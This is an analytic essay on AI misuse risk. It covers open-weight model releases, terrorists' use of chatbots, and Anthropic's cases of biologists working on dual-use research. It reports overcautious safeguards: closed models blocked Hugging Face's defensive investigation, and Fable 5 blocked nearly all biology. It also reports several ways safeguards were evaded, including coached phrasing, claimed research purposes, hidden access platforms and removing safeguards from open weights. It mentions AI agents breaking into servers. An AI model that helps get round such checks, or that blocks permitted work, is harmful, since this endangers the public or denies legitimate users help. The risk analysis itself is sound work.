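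The defence strategy that RAND (2026) published in August includes real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, which is impossible when someone runs an open model privately. The defence then depends more on screening DNA orders, so releasing the same model is more dangerous when that screening is poor.

### Marginal risk depends on the alternatives

As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and a newly published model would give each a 1% chance of success, or about ten successes a year. The marginal risk is the risk the release adds, which depends on how often the same people would have succeeded without it.

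| Best help available without the release | Chance of success | Successes the release adds per year |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good open model | 1% | 0 |
| A slightly worse open model | 0.9% | 1 |
| A much worse open model, plus an equally good closed one whose safeguards half the attackers get past | 0.6% | 4 |
| The same, but only a tenth get past | 0.28% | 7.2 |
| A much worse open model only | 0.2% | 8 |

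A developer therefore can't justify releasing a model's weights just by pointing to an equally capable closed model. If the closed model's safeguards work, most attackers don't have its capabilities yet. Better safeguards on closed models increase the marginal risk of open ones, because attackers then have worse alternatives.

The effect of a release also depends on how soon attackers would get the same help anyway. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another recent Chinese model performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. If a developer publishes a frontier model today, in the situation in the bottom row, and an equally good open model would have arrived in four to seven months, the release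 adds between 2.7 and 4.7 successes in total, rather than eight every year. This assumes that the rival would have published anyway, which may be wrong if developers are reacting to each other. Defenders also lose those months, which they could have used to fix flaws with the help of closed models.

Closed models have improved a great deal since the Kimi K3 evaluation. In December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, publishing the weights of either Astra model now would probably add much more risk than releasing Kimi K3 did. GLM-5.3 was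 worse at exploiting flaws than even GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Z.ai's figures.

### Many small additions

Several releases can each carry a low marginal risk but together add a large one, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. In the example above, suppose that attackers start with a 0.2% chance of success and eight developers, one after another, publish models that each raise it by 0.1 percentage points. Each release adds one expected successful attack a year, which a regulator might tolerate, but together they raise the expected total from two a year to ten.

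Open models' ExploitBench scores followed a similar pattern in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 had the best score in June, at 24%. Kimi K3 raised it to 32% in July, and GLM-5.3 reached 54% in August, according to Z.ai's figures as reported by KIberblick. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 matches the institutes' own, so the figures are probably comparable. Kimi K3 added only eight points, but the best open score more than doubled in about three months.

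A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, would show this build-up. But used alone, it would count against releasing a model even when an equally good one is already out and the release would change nothing. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether holding back a particular model would help, while a fixed baseline is better for deciding whether society needs stronger defences. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend should change their thresholds for release. That is sensible, but no developer controls the trend, so slowing it would take a government or an agreement among companies.

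### The case for open release

Some research, including part of AISI's safety work, requires direct access to a model's weights. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. The supplier cannot alter or withdraw a copy that a customer has downloaded, whereas everyone who relied on Fable 5 lost it in one evening. Open models can also be much cheaper. The bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

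The best example of open models' value for defence comes from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in the summer of 2026, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Anthropic's. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead. A trusted-access programme might also have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had been approved before the attack.

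In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought they were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have a financial stake, since Nvidia sells chips for running open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

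The benefits of a release, like the risks, depend on what the model adds to those already available. If researchers and hospitals already have a good open model, a slightly better one helps them only a little more. The case for publication is therefore strongest when a model helps with something existing open models can't do, but such a model may also give attackers something new.

In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the agency also recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved. The NTIA's conclusion is a poor guide to models that can complete a simulated network attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that opening the weights of some models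 might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate power.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* guesses that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. That is about seven times Righetti's figure of 14,000 for an AI that gives substantial help. The essay still concludes that releasing such models would do more good than harm, because open models reduce later risks, above all the risk of people losing control of AI. However, its author considers the benefits too uncertain to campaign for such releases. The conclusion depends on how much open models reduce the risk of losing control, and there is very little evidence about this. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely, but that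 finding doesn't show that open release makes it less likely.

### What developers can do before publication

A developer can start by testing what its model could do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, but few have reported doing so. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the evaluation standards they proposed, and most met none. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have had a published test of this kind before release. OpenAI found that the retrained model was less capable overall than its closed o3 model, and at most slightly better than existing open models on biology.

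A developer can also delay publishing the weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Vetted security partners tested it first, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the company added two weeks of safety evaluation. Z.ai published the weights on August 28.

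Waiting is valuable because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are released. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that its model has a hidden danger, and that the harm would equal the benefits of 100 months of open access. The expected harm equals five months of benefits. A two-month delay is worth it if the extra testing has at least a 40% chance of finding the danger if it exists. Two weeks of testing would delay the benefits less but would probably find less.

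#### Filtering the training data

The most promising protection is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) before training. The models did badly on tests of dangerous biological knowledge but did as well on other tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) meant to restore that knowledge.

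Those models had 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many, and a larger model might infer some of the information that was filtered out. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which capability.

This last problem is probably worse for hacking than for biology. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but skill at finding flaws in software is closely related to skill at writing it. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged faster than it expected.

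Filtering a model's training data may not protect it for long. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert working with an AI coding agent overcame this protection in a single weekend on Evo-2, an AI model for biology whose developers had left certain data out of its training. The researchers still judged the risk of misuse to be low, because other public models already outperformed Evo-2. This marginal-risk argument will not hold for a model that has the same protection but is ahead of all the others.

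#### Tamper resistance

Tamper resistance means training a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. Tse and colleagues report that some methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model only hide it, and that a little further training can bring it back. Saad Hossain, who led the study of 21 models, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe.

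Better methods would make safeguards more expensive to remove, which could stop a lone attacker with little money. But they would help much less if a well-funded group paid for the removal once and then shared the altered model. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that part of the present barrier is expertise in machine learning, which AI agents increasingly supply. A safeguard that looks hard to remove when the weights are published may be easy to remove two years later, and the developer cannot strengthen it in the copies people already have.

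## What terrorists have done with AI so far

Publishing a model like Kimi K3 makes a deliberate catastrophe more likely only if somebody is trying to cause one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did try. It had plenty of money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted to kill on a huge scale. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour. They killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

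Thirteen deaths is a low number for a group with Aum's resources and ambitions. The cult's sarin was impure, and its members had no good way to spread it and were rushing because they expected a police raid. Aum also tried to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, those killed nobody. Its scientists were well educated but new to this kind of work, and they could not easily ask outside experts why an experiment had failed.

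AI could most plausibly have helped with that last problem. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the think tank CNAS that AI able to troubleshoot failed experiments could help non-state groups acquire biological agents faster. Aum's trained scientists might have gained more from AI than the beginners in the Active Site trial did. AI would have helped less with getting materials, practising laboratory work or staying ahead of the police.

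A cult member who put such questions to a commercial AI service today would also leave a record, but that might not be enough to prevent an attack. Aum killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and was still free to attack Tokyo nine months later.

### How Boko Haram used chatbots

The most detailed evidence about a terrorist group using AI concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria that has split into two factions, one of them tied to Islamic State. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the University of Cambridge's programme on AI science and policy, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of how both factions use AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*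 that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026.

The former members said they started using AI in 2023. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Each faction set up an AI unit, which had paid subscriptions and answered fighters' questions. Instructors from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere taught them how to phrase requests, including ways to get around the safeguards (Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*). The units asked about captured weapons, explosives, tactics, failed attacks and how to avoid detection.

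One former fighter said the group used to send 200 men on a raid, and once lost 60 of them. With AI's help, the fighter said, the group learned that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. If 20 fighters can do the work of 200, the same force can attempt up to ten times as many raids, so better planning can increase the number of attacks as well as their chance of success.

All this depends on what former members remember and were willing to tell. Juelich interviewed each person about twice and could check whether their stories stayed the same, but there were only 27 witnesses. Those who had worked with AI might exaggerate its importance. Fighters also can't know how a raid would have gone without the advice, and a commander who has lost 60 men may rethink his tactics anyway. But Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade, which probably made people more candid. Graig Klein, a terrorism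 researcher at Leiden University, told reporters that the interviews supported his findings. Klein thinks AI mostly makes groups better at what they already do and is less likely to lead to new types of attack.

According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, so their accounts cover much weaker models than those now available. Some were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, but they described using AI for conventional fighting. Juelich says the known cases have not reached the catastrophic level that AI companies and security services warn about.

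### More than 30 cases and 70 deaths

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, keeps a count of violent incidents in which the people involved used AI. Its announcement *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers "mass violence" as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so some of the attackers may have had no political aim. The announcement does not list the cases or explain how the organisation chose them.

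"Linked" means that people died in an attack for which somebody had used AI, whether or not they would have died without it. Estimating how many deaths AI caused requires knowing how likely the attacks were to succeed without it. The table shows how much this matters for 70 deaths, using invented chances of success and assuming that AI affected only those chances.

| Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Deaths AI caused |
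|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | about 12 |
| 30% | 60% | 35 |
| 0% | 60% | 70 |

Court records and chat logs can show what an attacker asked an AI and what it answered, but they seldom show what the attacker would have done without it. Would-be terrorists can already find bomb-making information elsewhere online, as experts point out in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*. Tech Against Terrorism compared AI answers with web search results for nearly 2,500 prompts and 27 models, and judged that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond the search results. This is evidence that AI can provide better information, but a person who has it may still fail to carry out an attack.

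*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports an increase in AI use in its own database of plots. It reports that plotters used AI to learn about explosives and security, create images of the planned attack and refine their tactics. The increase is hard to interpret because the number of plots involving AI would rise as chatbots spread, even if AI were useless to terrorists. If a third of adults use chatbots, about a third of attackers probably do too, just as most of them carry phones.

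The true number of cases is probably higher. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, argues in a Combating Terrorism Center article that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, and that they cover only cases that reached a charge. Someone who runs an open model privately may leave no record for investigators. Boko Haram's attacks would enter a count of public cases only if a former member talked about the AI behind them. The tracker is therefore good evidence that attackers use AI, but weak evidence about how often they use it or how much difference it makes.

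### Do terrorists want new technology?

Sceptics argue that terrorists usually choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to use. They have mostly killed with guns, bombs, knives and vehicles, and their chemical and biological weapons in the last few decades have been rare and crude. On this view, AI will save terrorists time on propaganda and planning but won't enable violence on a new scale. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with groups relying mainly on commercial and open-source tools.

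Hadley accepts most of this reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion. An open model without safeguards is now cheap, simple and adaptable, and no company can see what the user is doing or cut off access. Hadley argues that this makes it close to an ideal technology for terrorists by the sceptics' own criteria.

The Boko Haram study shows that terrorists will adopt AI if it is easy to get. At least one group did so within months of ChatGPT's release. Its members didn't need open models, since they used the same commercial chatbots as everyone else. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes Juelich as saying that adoption was much faster, more extensive and more systematic than people had thought.

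But Hadley's reply covers only the chatbot, which may be cheap and familiar. The sceptics' argument also applies to biological weapons, which are neither. To bring a new scale of harm, AI would have to make an unfamiliar weapon much easier to build and use, and the laboratory evidence for that is still limited. Hadley's description also fits small open models better than the largest ones.

Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that AI had played an important role in teaching them to turn drones into weapons, which the sceptics' view doesn't fully explain. Armed drones were new for Boko Haram, but Islamic State had used them in Iraq years before ChatGPT. AI may therefore spread existing methods to groups that lacked them long before it helps anyone invent a new one. Juelich warns that such small gains can build up until a group can do something it could not do before.

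Familiar methods can also kill thousands of people. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 without any advanced weapon. An AI that helped a group plan such an attack would contribute to a catastrophe, even though it gave the group only what the sceptics call efficiency. Most conventional attacks are far smaller, though. If a group kills 1,000 people a year in 100 attacks and AI makes each attack 20% deadlier, AI causes 200 more deaths a year, but the average attack still kills only 12 people.

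This is partly why counterterrorism specialists and AI companies often misunderstand each other. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the companies should give conventional attacks about the same priority as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. That makes sense if a company wants to prevent as many deaths as it can in the next year, but one that mainly wants to prevent catastrophes has reason to keep concentrating on the rarer weapons.

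### Can AI change what people want to do?

AI can also affect whether someone attempts an attack in the first place. Hadley argues that even a model that refuses to give technical instructions may help a person justify a target or overcome doubts, or may treat the project as serious. These small effects could add up over a long conversation. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, has described people using chatbots for attack fantasies and manifestos as well as for practical help.

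The best-known case is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" called Sarai about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation has drawn attention to the case, and the reviewer's *Annual Report 2023* discusses chatbot radicalisation. Chail's conversations show that a chatbot can be part of someone's life while they prepare an attack, but not whether he would have given up without it.

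People who study radicalisation usually describe it as a slow, social process in which friends, grievances and chance all matter. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will turn large numbers of ordinary people into terrorists. But so few people attempt mass murder that even a few more would be a large increase. If ten people a year make a serious attempt and chatbots encourage five more to do so, expected harm rises by half, even if the chatbots teach them nothing.

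Confidence in AI could also lead a group to attempt something it wanted to do but had dismissed as impossible. One former Boko Haram member told Juelich, "We believe it knows everything". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which examines how smaller wars and AI together might affect catastrophic terrorism, describes a rise in the success rate of attempts as likely or probable, and a rise in their number as less certain.

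Overconfidence can ruin a plan, so more attempts do not always mean more harm. Aum spent years on biological weapons that killed nobody, and it might have killed more people if it had put the same effort into bombs. A group that trusts bad advice from a chatbot could make the same mistake, though this becomes less likely as models make fewer errors.

Safeguards can also deter people. Someone who fears that an AI company will report a suspicious conversation may never ask the question, or may give up the plan. If half of the people considering an attack gave up for this reason, monitoring would halve the number of attempts without blocking any requests. Others might use a knife or a car instead, which would still reduce the risk of a catastrophe. This effect is hard to measure because databases of terrorism cases don't include people who quietly give up.

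Deterrence also depends on where the attacker is. A teenager planning an attack in London has good reason to worry about the police, whereas Boko Haram's fighters were already at war with the Nigerian army and were evidently not deterred by the risk of losing a chatbot account. Publishing a model's weights removes this deterrent for anyone who can run the model privately.

### A pre-mortem on the first major attack

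*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, Harvard Belfer Center, October 2026) starts from the premise that terrorists have already used AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

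In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper said the team takes its thresholds for a major attack, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from laws like California's. The Tokyo sarin attack would probably qualify, so an attack can be major in this sense and still fall far short of a catastrophe that kills thousands.

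Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. For a closed model, the developer's mistake would be leaving out some of the available protections. Casper lists filtering hazardous research out of the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, and watching for users who keep asking about biological hazards. All of these together can make a model very secure, though not perfectly so. With open models, the decision to publish the weights matters more.

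Distributors decide whether to host altered copies of models. Casper says a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 models that users have modified to remove refusals. He sees governments' task as making terrible incidents less frequent and easier to endure. The choices companies and governments are making now will largely determine what happens, according to the Harvard Gazette's account of the paper.

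The first major attack would test Casper's expectation about safeguards. If the attackers used a closed model with every protection Casper recommends, that would count heavily against it. Suppose Casper is 90% sure that the attack will involve an open or poorly protected model, while a critic thinks the chance is only 50%. An attack with such a model would favour Casper's view by 1.8 to 1, while an attack with a well-protected model would favour the critic's by 5 to 1. One attack would not settle how most later attacks will happen.

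After a disaster, people will tend to call the model's safeguards poor because they failed. The prediction can therefore be tested fairly only if someone rates the main models' safeguards in advance, by a published standard.

Some of Casper's predictions about timing are easier to test than others. The prediction that "something's eventually going to happen" has no deadline, so no number of years without an incident could refute it. Casper also makes a more specific suggestion, that an open model might match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, given the usual lag. If no open model came close by the middle of 2027, that would be evidence that the lag was growing, and it would weaken the case for expecting a major cyberattack soon.

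The Boko Haram study only loosely fits the expectation about safeguards. Fighters got help from leading closed models, including Claude, which ranked among the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's tests. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These results mostly concern conventional violence, where safeguards are less consistent. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting guns. They were more helpful when users claimed to be doing research. Safeguards against biological weapons and hacking may be much stronger, as Casper believes.

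The first AI-assisted attack to kill more than 50 people might also be a conventional one, which the nine predictions do not cover. Boko Haram has killed that many people in a single attack several times. It is quite possible that the group used advice from a chatbot in one of those attacks since 2023 and that nobody outside it knows.

### How rare the combination has been

Many more groups have wanted weapons of mass destruction than have been able to use them. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bergen, 2026) describes a May 2003 fatwa in which a Saudi cleric approved using such weapons against large numbers of American civilians. People in al-Qaeda's circles had ample motive, but over the next two decades terrorists produced only crude weapons that killed few people.

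Governments have overestimated this threat before. In his article in Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, Bergen recalls that the United States invaded Iraq partly because it feared Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda, but he had none. The war and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

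Bergen nevertheless thinks that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. The alarm now comes from the heads of AI companies rather than from politicians, but that is a weak reason to take it more seriously than the old warnings. These executives know a lot about their models, but they have no special knowledge of who wants to use them for mass murder, and they have commercial interests.

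The historical record supports a low but imprecise estimate. If Aum is the only group in the past 50 years that both wanted to kill thousands with chemical or biological weapons and had a serious ability to make them, the average is one such group every 50 years. But with only one case, the true average could plausibly be anything from one every nine years to one every 2,000 years.

The record is also a better guide to future motives than to future competence, because AI is more likely to change what people can do than what they want. Suppose ten groups want to carry out such an attack over 50 years, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI raises each group's chance to 5%, that rises to about 40%, even though no more groups are trying. Past failures are evidence for the 1%, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI will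 raise it to 5%.

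## Users whose intentions cannot be read: biological research on Claude

An AI company has to judge its users' intentions before any harm occurs, mostly from what they type. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, describes five cases in which the company tried to judge the intentions of working biologists. It describes their work as research that could support the development of biological weapons, but does not claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

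The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it calls adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside a count for laboratories in countries that Anthropic serves, where much of the same work presumably goes on.

### The five cases

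| Research | What users wanted from Claude | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible or better at evading immunity | Help with a grant application | Blocked the requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data and writing | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Allowed it |
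| A catalogue of animal venoms, used to design painkillers and other drugs | Help building the catalogue and design software | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Help with the research and progress reports | Allowed most of it |

All five cases involved people who got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain regions. In the first case, the application suggested that civilians would do the research, but at a military institute. This led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. The platform's operator had arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The research also continued, and Claude later edited some of the text.

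The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, thinks the scientists in all five cases could have managed without AI. He is more concerned that AI opens such methods to more people and might discover new ways to make viruses more harmful. Wain-Hobson quotes these remarks in *Anthropic Park 2* while reviewing reactions to the cases.

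People like these are much closer to being able to cause a catastrophe than the beginners in the Active Site trial. They have training, funding and laboratories, and the bird flu group probably had samples of the virus. If one of them wanted to build a weapon, the remaining steps would be easier than for a beginner. The five cases contain almost no evidence about whether anyone had that intention, which is the first step towards a deliberate catastrophe. Some of the work could also cause an epidemic through a laboratory accident, whatever its purpose.

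### Why the work doesn't reveal its purpose

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of medical research that could look like weapons work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. The smallpox-related project is ambiguous in the same way, since a scientist who knows how a virus evades the immune system could use that knowledge to weaken the virus or to preserve that ability.

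Users also choose what to disclose. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon and kill everybody, as Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports. (That headline goes well beyond what Anthropic claims.)

The user may not know the purpose of the research either. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers on a biological weapons effort, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An honest answer from one of them about its purpose would have been wrong. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, so some researchers today could be in the same position.

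#### What hiding shows

Wain-Hobson, a virologist, reasonably argues that conscientious researchers doing basic science would not hide their identity or get around safeguards, but people in a banned region have to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including a cancer study. Suppose one in 100 researchers in such a region works on a weapon, all of those hide their location, and 90% of the others do too. Learning that a researcher hid their location then raises the probability that they work on a weapon from 1% to only about 1.1%.

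Other kinds of concealment are more suspicious. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Even that has innocent explanations, such as protecting unpublished results.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its rules on regions, so it did not need to determine the users' intent, which would have been much harder. But a scientist who did the same work at a university in a permitted country would not have broken those rules.

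#### Experts reading the same cases

Specialists disagreed about what Anthropic had found. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many or all of the experiments were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Wain-Hobson says in *Anthropic Park* that the only reason to do work like the first project today is to threaten or do harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the report before its release, called the cases "chilling" and state-sponsored, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

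Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' affiliations and funding, and other evidence of such a programme in the country. His argument is the strongest in this debate. An AI company might be able to gather some of that evidence, but a classifier that checks a single exchange has almost none of it.

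### Changing only the stated purpose

In the tests of 27 models described earlier, Tech Against Terrorism also measured how much a user's stated purpose affects compliance. It worded each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research. Models complied with 17% of the openly harmful versions and 42% of the research versions, although the technical content was identical.

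Part of this difference is sensible, because models should refuse someone who says they want to kill people and should often help a real researcher. But anyone can claim to be a researcher. Comparing these two versions also can't show how much of the difference comes from admitting a harmful purpose and how much from claiming a good one. If models had complied with about 42% of the requests that gave no purpose, the research claim would have gained the user nothing.

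In 15% of all answers, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so failure to recognise danger was not always the problem.

These tests were a small pilot. Each was a single question in English with no follow-up, and together they covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, including two whose safeguards had already been removed. Tech Against Terrorism also graded the answers itself, and another group might draw the line between help and refusal differently. The subject was terrorism in general, and the 17% and 42% are averages across very different models. The results show that wording can matter a great deal, but they don't estimate how easily someone could mislead Claude about virology.

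### Finding ten people among ten million

Even a detector that nobody could mislead with a false claim would have trouble, because so few users are malicious. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 10 want to build a biological weapon. A detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 malicious users

9,999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000 innocent users

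Only about one flagged user in 10,000 is malicious. The company could next check each flagged account's history, such as its earlier requests and whether it shares payment details with banned accounts. Suppose this check still flags 80% of the malicious users and 5% of the innocent ones. Suppose also that experts review the remaining cases, and that they correctly identify 90% of the malicious users and wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent ones.

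| After | Malicious users still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Innocent users per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 9.9 | 100,000 | 10,100 |
| Account history | 7.9 | 5,000 | 630 |
| Expert review | 7.1 | 100 | 14 |

The experts need about 2,500 hours to review the 5,000 accounts at half an hour each. Without the history check, they would need 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 years of one person's work. But the extra checks let about three of the ten malicious users escape. The company also has to keep people's conversations, including unpublished research, long enough to examine them.

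Like Fable's layers of safeguards, these checks would probably make overlapping errors, so real results would be worse. A malicious user with a new account also has no history to check.

The false alarms may also fall mostly on biologists, as they did with Fable. If 50,000 of the 10 million users study dangerous viruses or toxins, a detector could flag all of them and still have a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%.

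#### Vetting first

Vetting changes the population that the detector has to search. Suppose the company withholds research biology from the public and invites scientists to apply. All 50,000 researchers apply, and the company approves 95% of them. It rejects seven of the ten malicious users because they have no laboratory or credentials, but approves the other three, who are real scientists. Among the approved users, the same detector raises about 475 false alarms and probably finds all three malicious users. That is about 160 false alarms for each malicious user found, down from 10,100.

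The drawback is that 50,000 people have to apply and wait, and 2,500 legitimate researchers get turned away. The detector may also be less accurate for the approved scientists, since legitimate virology looks more like weapons work than ordinary conversation does. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them, it would raise 9,500 false alarms.

#### What to do with a flagged user

A one-in-10,000 chance that a user is malicious may be a good enough reason to give them a weaker model, though it would be far too low to justify reporting them to the police. Suppose each false alarm costs an innocent user $10 in lost time, or $1 million in total. If each of the 9.9 malicious users had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic with the stronger model and none without it, blocking their access to it would lower the probability of an epidemic by about 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would be worth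 $1 million if the epidemic did more than about $1 billion in damage, and a pandemic would easily exceed that.

This favours broad blocking with mild consequences, but it assumes that blocked users cannot get help from another source. In Anthropic's first case, the platform already had another company's model available. If malicious users can get nine-tenths of the help elsewhere, the block removes only a tenth of the risk, and the epidemic would have to do about $10 billion in damage to justify the same inconvenience.

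### Blocking topics, requests or people

A company can block a whole topic for everyone, judge each request, or verify the person and give approved people more freedom.

| Policy | Whom it mainly stops | Who may still get help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the topic | Beginners, impostors and experts alike, on that model | People who switch to another model | Nearly all biologists lose access |
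| Judge each request | People who ask for something plainly dangerous or admit their purpose | Skilled people whose requests look like normal research | Some legitimate requests fail |
| Verify the person | Anonymous users and people without credentials | Insiders, state scientists and users of hijacked accounts | Delay, paperwork and exclusion |

#### The topic

Anthropic came close to the first policy when it launched Fable 5 in June. The company blocked almost all biology questions because its tests showed that the model could significantly help a malicious user. It says the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months while it developed more precise classifiers.

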